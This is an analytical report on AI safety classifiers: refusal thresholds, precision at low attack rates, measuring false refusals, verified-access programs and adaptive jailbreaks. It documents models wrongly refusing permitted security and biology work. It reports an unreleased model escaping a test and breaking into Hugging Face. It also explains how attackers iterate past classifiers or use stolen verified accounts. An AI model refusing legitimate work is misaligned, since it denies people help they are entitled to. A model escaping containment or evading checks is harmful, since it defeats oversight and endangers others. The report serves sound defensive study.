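A refusal reveals more about whether code is flawed when the classifier rarely blocks harmless code. A program might have 1,000 functions, 10 of which have a serious flaw. If the classifier blocks six of those 10 and 5% of the rest, it blocks about 56 functions, of which roughly 11% are flawed. Each refusal is then weak evidence of a flaw, but an attacker can still use it to decide which functions to read first. If the provider improves the classifier so that it blocks only 1% of the sound functions, the flawed share rises to about 38%. Fewer programmers are then refused by mistake, but each refusal gives an attacker stronger evidence of a flaw.

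## Setting the threshold between missed attacks and false refusals

Raising a classifier's threshold makes it refuse fewer harmless requests but miss more attacks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this trade-off for Qwen3Guard. The table covers 105 harmful requests that another model, Gemma 4, answered at least once in eight tries when they were worded indirectly, along with harmless prompts from WildChat.

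| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |

Every column shows the same classifier at a different threshold. Moving from 1% to 2% adds 21 percentage points of recall, while moving from 5% to 10% adds only 6. The best column for a provider depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common attacks are, which the table doesn't show.

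Karne counts only requests the model would answer, because catching a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents little harm. Most published recall figures include both kinds of request. The seven monitors in Karne's main test had thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. For indirectly worded requests, their detection rates were 1.1 to 6.4 times as high when the model refused as when it answered. A provider that tests a classifier on all harmful requests will therefore tend to overestimate how much protection it adds.

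### When blocking is worth it

Suppose a request has a probability p of being an attack. Blocking it is a mistake if it was harmless, which costs C_false. Answering it is a mistake if it was an attack, which costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_false

cost of answering = p × C_miss

Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranging gives the rule:

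block if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

For a question about making a virus spread more easily between people, the provider might decide that wrongly answering is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing. Under the rule, the service then blocks the request if p is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Even if the person asking is 99% likely to be a student, the expected harm from answering equals that of 100 false refusals, while the expected harm from blocking is less than that of one.

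Suppose a provider forbids jokes that bully real people, and a user asks for a rude joke about their boss. The worst result is a nasty joke that the user could have written without help, so a miss might be half as bad as a false refusal. The threshold is then 1/1.5, or about 67%. If the request has a 50% chance of breaking the policy, it falls below the threshold and the model should tell the joke.

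Estimating C_miss is the hard part. The 10,000 could come from multiplying the harm of a disaster as bad as ten billion false refusals by a one-in-a-million chance that this answer causes it. Nobody knows either number well, and if the chance is one in 100,000, the threshold should be ten times lower. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, proposes a more systematic method. The developer has red-teamers attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to evade them, and enters that estimate into a numerical model of the risk.

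C_miss also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many other models could find the same flaw, the company thinks it helps to let Fable find and fix it, since refusing would hinder defenders and do little to stop attackers.

Because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic", Anthropic similarly accepted that Fable 5's classifiers would wrongly block many legitimate questions. In cybersecurity, it gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than it gave earlier models. This margin blocks a large fraction of requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

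A provider can't apply the rule by comparing a classifier's score with 0.01% or 67%, because the score may not be a true probability. In an extreme case from Karne's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard's scores were so close to 1 that the threshold for flagging 1% of harmless prompts was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and a request with a score of 0.999 would have passed. Rounding errors decided some of the verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of verdicts changed from one run to the next. Providers therefore usually set a threshold by how many harmless requests it flags.

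### Why most flags are wrong

If attacks are rare, most of the requests flagged by even a very good classifier will be harmless. The first column in this table is for a classifier that blocks requests, and the second is for one that sends conversations for review. The numbers of attacks are invented. The second column uses the recall and false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues reported for self-assessment, and assumes that the comparison classifier made no mistakes.

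| | Blocking | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000,000 requests | 1,000,000 conversations |
| Harmful | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 1% |
| Correct flags | 95 | 780 |
| False flags | about 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 7.2% |

The blocking classifier refuses about 53 harmless requests for every attack it stops. That ratio seems reasonable when the attacks seek help with bioweapons, but far too high when they seek rude jokes. If the blocking classifier had the review classifier's 1% false positive rate, it would refuse about 100,000 harmless requests, or more than 1,000 for each attack it stopped.

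A 1% rate is more tolerable for review because a false flag takes some of a reviewer's time and the user may never notice. At a minute each, one person would need about 180 hours to read the 10,770 flags in the second column and find the 780 harmful conversations. The provider can start with the most urgent flags or have a stronger model discard the obvious mistakes first.

Precision depends on the share of cases assumed to be malicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict harmful behavior before it happens, assumes 8%. At that rate, the blocking classifier in the table would have a precision of 99.4% instead of 1.9%, with the same recall and false positive rate. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of malicious cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that just meets both thresholds would flag about 2.8% of harmless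 cases. If one case in 1,000 were malicious, about 2.6% of that monitor's flags would be correct.

Providers rarely know how common attacks are, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible attack rates. The paper is about defenses against faked audio and video, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreak detection.

An average such as 53 harmless refusals per attack can hide a bad choice of threshold, because the last few attacks a classifier catches usually cost far more than the first. For Karne's classifier and a million requests with 1,000 attacks, each step to a lower threshold has this price:

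| Change in harmless requests flagged | Extra attacks caught | Extra harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests per extra attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 210 | 9,990 | 48 |
| From 2% to 5% | 170 | 29,970 | 176 |
| From 5% to 10% | 60 | 49,950 | 833 |

If a missed attack is as bad as 100 false refusals, the provider should take only the first step. If it is as bad as 10,000, all three steps are worthwhile. However, the rule counts the harm of each refusal separately and doesn't account for people giving up on the service altogether. A service that refused 10% of harmless requests might lose most of its users.

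### Requests, sessions and users

A false positive rate of 0.05% per request sounds negligible, but a programmer working with an agent can easily make 100 requests in a session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ = 4.9%

Over 20 such sessions in a month, it rises to about 63%.

The errors aren't independent, however. If an earlier message triggered a flag and is still in the conversation, the next request may well trigger one too. If false refusals come in runs of ten, the rate per request is still 0.05%, but only about 0.5% of sessions are affected, each with ten refusals instead of one. Ten refusals in a row would probably end the session, so the lower share of affected sessions isn't necessarily an improvement.

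False refusals also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. If 1% of users work on subjects that trigger false refusals 5% of the time, and everyone else never gets any, the average rate is again 0.05%, but those users are wrongly refused about once every 20 requests.

According to Willison, Anthropic expected the roughly 0.03% of traffic affected by its hidden limits on AI developers to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If all the affected traffic came from those organizations, and each sent an average number of requests overall, the limits would have affected at least 30% of their requests.

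Test scores can show the same concentration. The article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures, so refusals must have affected more than a third of the questions. These refusals were false, since the testers were only asking exam questions.

Rates per session are also hard to compare with rates per request. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, so fewer than 5% did. A session rate of 5% would correspond to about 0.05% of requests if every session had 100 independent requests, but about 0.5% if every session had ten. Some of those fallbacks were presumably correct.

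### Measuring false refusals in real conversations

To measure false refusals, a provider needs conversations it can assume are harmless. Public chat logs such as WildChat are convenient because they contain requests from real people and any researcher can use them. The provider runs the classifier on these conversations and adjusts the threshold until the classifier flags, say, 0.1% of them.

Measuring a very low false-flag rate requires a large sample. At a rate of 0.05%, a provider would expect five false flags in 10,000 harmless chats. If it found five, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.02% to 0.12%. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take around 200,000 chats.

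A threshold set on one collection of conversations may flag a different share of another. Anthropic set two versions of its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries on its own service. In Karne's tests, the thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat, another public collection. Karne used only the first message of each conversation and left out anything longer than 512 tokens, so the tests would be little evidence about long conversations even if the shares had matched.

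The error can be much larger for a detector that depends on particular wording. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested an agent guardrail that compares texts for similarity. Its threshold gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On 192 new harmless replies from each, with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. A true rate above about 1.6% would probably have produced at least one false alarm in the first sample, so chance can't explain the increase. Raising the threshold had also reduced the real problems the guardrail caught in the first model's replies from 11 of 19 to one.

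Running the classifier in shadow mode on live traffic avoids unrepresentative logs, but it can't show how users would have reacted to a refusal. A user might have given up after the first refusal or deleted the sentence that triggered it, and either would have changed every later request. The flags it produces are also unlabelled.

Without labels, the provider knows only the flag rate, which counts both correct and false flags. Anthropic's 0.05% figure from its shadow run is a flag rate because its paper defines it as the share of queries refused, although the company's announcement calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". If real attacks made up 0.02% of all queries and the system caught them all, the false positive rate would be about 0.03%. The flag rate can also fall because attackers have gone elsewhere, even if the classifier is no better.

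Someone has to read a sample of flags to separate the correct ones from the false ones. If 180 of 200 randomly chosen flags are wrong, about 90% of all flags are false, so a 0.05% flag rate implies a false positive rate of about 0.045%. This estimate is close because nearly all traffic is harmless. The sample can't measure recall, since it contains no missed attacks, and reviewers can only read it if the provider has kept the conversations.

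A provider also has to count the model's own refusals. Anthropic found very low rates of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) when it tested Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, wellbeing and bias. The classifiers, however, were still blocking many requests from biologists.

### Test sets of harmless requests that look harmful

Ordinary chats contain few difficult cases, so researchers also write harmless requests that resemble attacks. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which a crude check might confuse with a question about shooting a person. XSTest (2024) contains 250 harmless prompts with such alarming words. OR-Bench (2025) contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects, often worded indirectly.

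These tests are good for revealing a classifier that reacts to vocabulary, but they consist entirely of hard cases, so they can't be used to estimate how many people a live service will refuse. XSTest is also small. Qwen3Guard flagged only one of its prompts at the 1% WildChat threshold, but that is 0.4% of the test, eight times the 0.05% rate in Anthropic's shadow run. Both tests use isolated prompts, so they don't measure false refusals that build up over a conversation.

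Results also depend on how researchers identify refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) looked for typical refusal words in the reply. This method takes little compute, but it could count "I'm sorry your dog is ill" as a refusal and miss a polite reply that avoids the question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), which still used both XSTest and OR-Bench, had a language model sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals.

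Training a classifier on a test for false refusals can make it miss more harmful requests. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts, and it caught 42% of indirectly worded harmful requests. After Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench to the training data, it caught only 4%. The added prompts are indirectly worded and all labelled safe, so the classifier apparently learned to treat indirect wording as safe, even though many attackers use it.

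Newer tests include whole conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, describes a test set with 60 single-turn and 40 multi-turn conversations for each type of harm. People wrote all of them, and about half are adversarial. Testers grade the request at each turn from C1 to C4 (clearly harmful) and check whether the model's response suits that grade. Beam complied with 70.8% of requests at C2, the milder of two gray levels. The report conservatively counts failures at this level as over-refusals. At C3, the more worrying gray level, Beam refused or steered away from 83.4% of requests.

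Scoring each turn can reveal when a model refuses a harmless follow-up because of something earlier in the conversation. However, every multi-turn conversation in the set includes at least one request at C3 or C4, and the average length is three turns. The set therefore can't show how often the model would interrupt a session of 100 harmless requests.

CarryOnBench, a test described in *Useless but Safe?* (2026), measures whether a model recovers after misjudging a harmless user. It contains 5,970 simulated conversations that open with a request that looks harmful but has a harmless purpose, which the user then explains. The 14 models gave these users the following share of the harmless information they needed:

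| What the user wrote | Information provided |
|---|---|
| The suspicious-looking request alone | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| The request with its purpose stated at once | 25.1% to 72.1% |
| The request, with the purpose explained over later turns | 37.0% to 75.2% |

Thirteen of the 14 models ended up providing more help when the explanation came later than when it came with the request. A test that stops after the first reply therefore overstates how much help an honest user loses, at least if the user is willing to keep explaining. But an attacker can give the same explanation, and a model that believed everyone would do well on a test of whether it helps after an explanation. A provider therefore also needs to test the model on conversations where the explanation is false. If a classifier blocks the request before the model answers, the user may not get a chance to explain it to the model.

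Neither test covers long, ordinary sessions in which nothing looks suspicious until a stray phrase at turn 60. Providers have many such sessions in their own traffic, and a labelled sample would probably be more useful than another collection of tricky prompts.

### Catching more attacks without refusing more people

A change improves a classifier only if it catches more attacks at the same false positive rate, or wrongly refuses fewer people at the same recall. Checking this requires harmless text similar to the attacks. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), one probe with a threshold set on plainly worded harmless prompts flagged 72% to 79% of the reworded harmful prompts that the model had answered. But when the paper's monitors were allowed only as many false positives on reworded harmless prompts as the model's own refusals produced,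 they were no better than the model at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Better training data can improve a classifier. Karne rewrote each harmful training request in three ways, from indirect to blunt, and did the same with harmless requests, including some with alarming words, so every style of wording appeared under both labels. Karne also penalized the classifier for changing its earlier scores on harmless text. At the 1% WildChat threshold, its recall on the indirectly worded requests rose from 24% to 88%, but the share of XSTest it flagged also rose, from 0.4% to 4.8%.

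The retrained version is clearly better when the two versions are compared at thresholds where they flag a similar share of XSTest, although the result above looks mixed. The original flagged 8.0% of XSTest at a threshold where it caught 62% of the harmful requests and flagged 5% of WildChat. The retrained version flagged 8.6% at a threshold where it caught 90% and flagged 2% of WildChat. However, all the requests were single messages in English.

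The model's own refusals can improve in the same way. Kim and Kim found that training a model on stock refusal phrases makes it rely on superficial cues. Training it only on the reasons for refusing led to fewer false refusals and kept safety about the same.

Wider context can reduce both missed attacks and false refusals. Anthropic's exchange classifier refused less production traffic than the separate classifiers and seemed harder to attack, though it was also a larger model.

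A second stage improves the trade-off by examining the doubtful cases more carefully, and attacks are also much more common among those cases. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of 10 million requests, including 98 of the 100 attacks, about one in 5,600 requests at the second stage is an attack, compared with one in 100,000 overall.

Adding more monitors is less useful. Karne tried all 21 pairs of seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor did, with thresholds set so that each pair flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts. No pair beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two scores helped in only one case. A second monitor added little because the monitors tended to miss the same indirectly worded requests.

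Anthropic got better results by combining its probe with a separate classifier, perhaps because both also take the reply as input. Working instructions in a reply are harder to disguise than the intent of a question.

Fallback leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged but lowers C_false because the user still gets an answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of how much. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. If the two groups of tasks were equally hard, fallback lost about 23% of the model's value on the diverted tasks, whereas a refusal would have lost all of it.

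Suppose a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a refusal, which puts the blocking threshold at a 1% probability of harm. If fallback is only 23% as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.23%. The provider could then divert roughly four times as many harmless requests with the same total inconvenience to users, and catch more attacks. The 23% is an average, though, and fallback is as bad as a refusal for someone whose task only Fable can do.

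## Who is refused by mistake, and access for verified users

Falling back to a weaker model helps least when a task needs the strongest one, and some people with such tasks are among those classifiers block most often. Security staff study attacks, vaccine researchers grow pathogens, and AI safety researchers try to make models misbehave. Their requests can look much like misuse, so people in a few professions are often refused by mistake even when the average rate of false refusals is low.

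When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards acted in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or exploits. The launch version sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 by design, so a biologist could have triggered the safeguards in almost every session.

Complaints about the rerouting began at once, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports complaints from some users that Fable blocked their first message. Its headline is misleading because Anthropic's 5% counts every time the safeguards acted, on any subject. The complaints about first messages are anecdotes with no reported rate.

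### Security staff

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) provides the best measurement of mistaken refusals in security work. It used 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend computer networks. Leading language models refused requests containing security-related words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning but neutral wording. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware.

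The two sets of requests meant the same thing, so the gap is good evidence that the models reacted to vocabulary. The rates may not apply to a working security team, and the study appeared three months before Fable 5.

Telling the models that the work was authorized raised the refusal rate, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests that they treated the explanation as a sign of an attack. Yet attackers in Cisco Talos's logs often got help by falsely making the same claim. The models and tasks differed, so these findings don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a typed claim of permission is unreliable for everyone.

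A refusal can do harm during an emergency. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, describes the July break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model, which had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately removed its guardrails. When Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bianco points out that most security teams couldn't have switched as quickly as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting such models. Bianco advises these teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a replacement ready.

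Safeguards can interrupt smaller jobs too. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. An open model, GLM 5.3, eventually confirmed the problem and helped fix it. Two anecdotes can't show how common such refusals are, but the second involves the kind of routine repair that Anthropic says people can do without special access.

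OpenAI also accepted more friction for benign users when it tightened GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards in July. It reported blocking roughly ten times more "potentially harmful" activity, but that category can include defenders' work as well as attackers', so readers can't tell from the figure how many of the extra blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity safeguards in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. It also calls this 60% fewer false positives, but some interventions are correct, so the two measures aren't quite the same.

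Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits for them. A request that Anthropic would have deliberately blocked in August could therefore go through in September even if the classifier was no more accurate. Penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates even for routine security tasks.

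### Biologists and AI safety researchers

Biology requests are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated snake venom toxins that make blood pressure crash. Producing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

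Anthropic released the narrower classifier in its own apps and API on August 6. The company had rewritten its list of allowed and forbidden content with more detailed exceptions, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier correctly allows those requests, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary.

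The change mainly helps people who want to understand a lab result, study for an exam or get support with clinical work. Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so a virologist may have noticed little improvement.

OpenAI has measured how often the model itself wrongly refuses low-risk requests involving advanced biology. It also reports what share of replies to the most severe requests were not unsafe.

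| Model | Benign biology requests refused | Replies to severe requests that were not unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 94.3% |

False refusals nearly disappeared, though safety fell slightly. But the table covers only the model's own behavior, and the external monitor can still block a biologist using the live service. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

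There is less evidence about AI safety researchers. Fable's safeguard on building cutting-edge language models, which Anthropic first hid and then made visible, now covers a narrow set of tasks, which Anthropic lists as infrastructure for training on many machines, the design of AI chips, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. A safety researcher who trains large models could trigger it. One who tests whether models will help with weapons seems more likely to trigger the biology or cybersecurity classifiers, because the test questions are dangerous requests.

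In the one direct test, the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out AI safety research as an agent. OpenAI reports that the institute found no case in which the model refused. This result may not predict how the model would respond to someone asking for jailbreak prompts to try on another system.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

Loosening the safeguards for everyone would help attackers as well as these professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it. With verified access, the provider loosens the safeguards only after checking evidence that a user can't simply type, such as a passport, a company registration or a professional certificate.

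OpenAI started its program in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its monitors sent suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2, and affected users could get the stronger model back by proving their identity. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI said it hoped very few people would need to do this, and that it planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on individual requests. By July, it was applying extra checks to whole accounts again. It also said it might prompt users with risky activity to apply for trusted access.

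The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity project. It gained Blue and Red tiers in August (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Anthropic's equivalent has had three tiers since October (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking vulnerabilities and repairs |
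| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, developing exploits |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Much the same as Blue |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Much the same as Red |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |

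An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key for signing in. Organizations may have to describe their security work and provide information for verification. Red requires stronger checks. Even after approval, the standard safeguards stay on until someone enables Daybreak for the request.

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol unless the user has Red. A defender with Blue therefore has to choose between the newest models and looser safeguards. Red also includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized security model. Organizations with separate approval can also use its successor. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI trained the successor to stay within the scope that researchers set.

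Anthropic includes its strongest models in every access tier. Even an individual with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. That person must show government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organization must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. It must prove its competence too, which a testing firm could do with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

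Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent in all three tiers. It also warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked. OpenAI also keeps its usage policies and some safeguards in place, even for Red.

Biologists have separate programs. OpenAI's requires proof of identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which had enrolled its first participants by September, gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. Each of Anthropic's programs loosens the safeguards only in its own subject, so neither helps an AI safety researcher who triggers the classifier for language model development.

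Verification can establish who a security engineer is and where she works, but not that she has permission to attack a particular server today. Anthropic asks companies' and governments' own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That confirmation is still only a claim, but it comes from a named organization that can lose its access for lying.

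### Objections to verified access

One complaint is how long approval takes. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, down from seven business days in October. Red Team Access takes two weeks, or longer at the moment because of high demand. While Anthropic considers an application for a higher tier, it gives the applicant a lower tier they qualify for. A company with a security team can apply before it needs access, but a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait two days. An ordinary developer is also unlikely to apply until a block has interrupted their work.

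techtipsy also objects to handing over a passport, and doubts that the company can keep it from leaking. Anthropic replies that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic can view these records but doesn't copy the images. Persona may use the data only for verification and for improving its fraud prevention. This protects the documents if someone breaks into Anthropic, but not if someone breaks into Persona.

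Businesses may also have to let Anthropic store their conversations, because the program relies on human review of suspicious activity. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded all organizations with zero data retention. Now an organization with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can join and keep zero data retention for internal work, so techtipsy's complaint that applicants forfeit any exemption was too broad. Other organizations still have to accept storage, though eligible ones should be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead once it is generally available.

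OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, but a customer can have both. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing.

The rules most restrict small teams and people who work alone. Neither company lets freelance penetration testers apply for its penetration testing tier. OpenAI says some individuals may get Red access as an exception, but they can't apply for one. At Anthropic, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Its business registration must also be at least a year old, which excludes new firms even if their staff are excellent. Anthropic requires further approval for client work, and OpenAI directs companies with customer-facing products to a separate partner program.

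Checking that a person is competent and honest may not be enough. Anthropic also considers where an organization operates, whether a government could force it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That could help a small water company that can't afford a security team, but it couldn't help the freelancer, whose obstacle is the eligibility rule rather than cost.

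Attackers can avoid these restrictions by using open models. Bianco names GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as capable models with far fewer restrictions, and notes that people can also remove the refusal training from other models. Bianco argues that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders who accept the restrictions increasingly don't get a better model in return.

The providers' case for blocking requests depends on how much more their models can do than the alternatives available to attackers. Anthropic aims to withhold help that attackers couldn't get from other sources. That doesn't justify blocking techtipsy's one-line repair, which an open model could do, but it may justify withholding exploits that only the strongest models can write. As open models improve, there will be fewer such exploits, and blocks that once made sense will mostly inconvenience defenders. Similarly,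 OpenAI expected in February that many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open ones, would soon be widely available, and it wanted defenders to have its best models first.

### When someone steals a verified account

Verification makes an account more valuable to steal. If a thief gets into the account of a security engineer whose employer has Red Team Access, the thief also gets the looser safeguards, and a request for an exploit looks normal beside the engineer's earlier work. Having checked the engineer's passport doesn't establish who is using the account now.

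Both companies therefore require stronger protection for these accounts. A physical security key works only with the genuine website, so a thief who tricks the engineer into typing her password on a fake page still can't sign in. For individuals with Daybreak, OpenAI turns off passwords and text-message codes, but someone who loses every sign-in method and the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

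A thief might instead steal an API key, the code that lets a program use the account. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace these keys at least every seven days. A key that is replaced weekly and stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. Defense Access will stop allowing long-lived keys on December 15, and the two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys on Anthropic's developer platform. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key should not work from the thief's own computer.

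These measures do much less if the thief controls the engineer's laptop while she is signed in. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to control their staff's devices and limit outgoing connections, which makes this harder, but only Specialized Access explicitly requires malware protection. No sign-in method can stop an engineer from misusing her own account.

The remaining safeguards may block someone who steals an account and asks for help with extortion or a denial-of-service attack. A quiet break-in is harder to catch because it can follow the same steps as an authorized test. Anthropic advises customers to reserve the higher tiers for the people who need them. This reduces the damage from a stolen account, since one with only Defense Access doesn't allow everything that Red Team Access does.

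Once a thief is using the engineer's account, the best evidence of the theft may be a target that has nothing to do with her employer. If Anthropic stores the conversations, its reviewers could notice this after an automated flag. The zero data retention exemption makes the program acceptable to private businesses, but it also makes a stolen account harder to detect, because reviewers would have no earlier conversations to examine. The employer may have the best chance of noticing, because it knows which systems the engineer should be testing and whether she is on holiday.

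## How well the checks hold against attackers who adapt

An attacker without a stolen account can still get past the standard checks by changing the request after each refusal until one version works. Most published recall figures come from fixed test sets, so they don't measure how well a classifier withstands these repeated attempts.

To test a classifier on a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand, the developer usually runs it once on each attack and counts how many it catches. An adaptive attacker, however, uses each refusal to decide what to try next.

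A classifier that catches every example of 19 kinds of attack and none of a 20th has 95% recall on a test set with 50 examples of each kind. An attacker who picks a kind at random and gives up after one refusal succeeds 5% of the time, but one who tries a new kind after each refusal always succeeds, after 10 or 11 attempts on average, and can then keep using the kind that works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses had stopped nearly all attacks in their developers' own tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while fixed attacks succeeded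 in none.

One reason for the gap is that developers often test on lists of known jailbreaks. Those attacks worked against some earlier model, but the developer of a new defense has usually had time to prepare for them.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defense by itself and assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. A live service combines several defenses and can close an attacker's account, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed against ChatGPT or Claude. But the results are a good reason not to trust a near-perfect score on a fixed test.

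### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could argue that any detector will fail in the same way:

1. Detectors learn from attacks that their developers already know about.
2. Any detector that people are willing to use will miss some other attacks.
3. Attackers can see when an attempt fails, and try again.
4. So someone will eventually get past any detector that stays the same.

Detectors rely only partly on learning from known attacks, since a classifier trained to recognize forbidden content can also stop an unfamiliar technique that doesn't disguise the content.

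The argument also assumes that the detector is usable. A detector that refused every request would leave attackers no gap to find, but it would make the service worthless. A provider could make retrying harder by hiding its refusals, but Anthropic's brief experiment with a hidden safeguard showed that this treats honest users badly.

The evidence suggests that attackers who adapt can eventually get past the checks. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the period when GPT-5 was new, that the UK's AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, though finding them was getting much harder. Providers also accept that their defenses have limits. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant. The useful disagreement is about how long a successful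 attack takes and how much harm an attacker can do after getting through.

### Time, accounts and repairs

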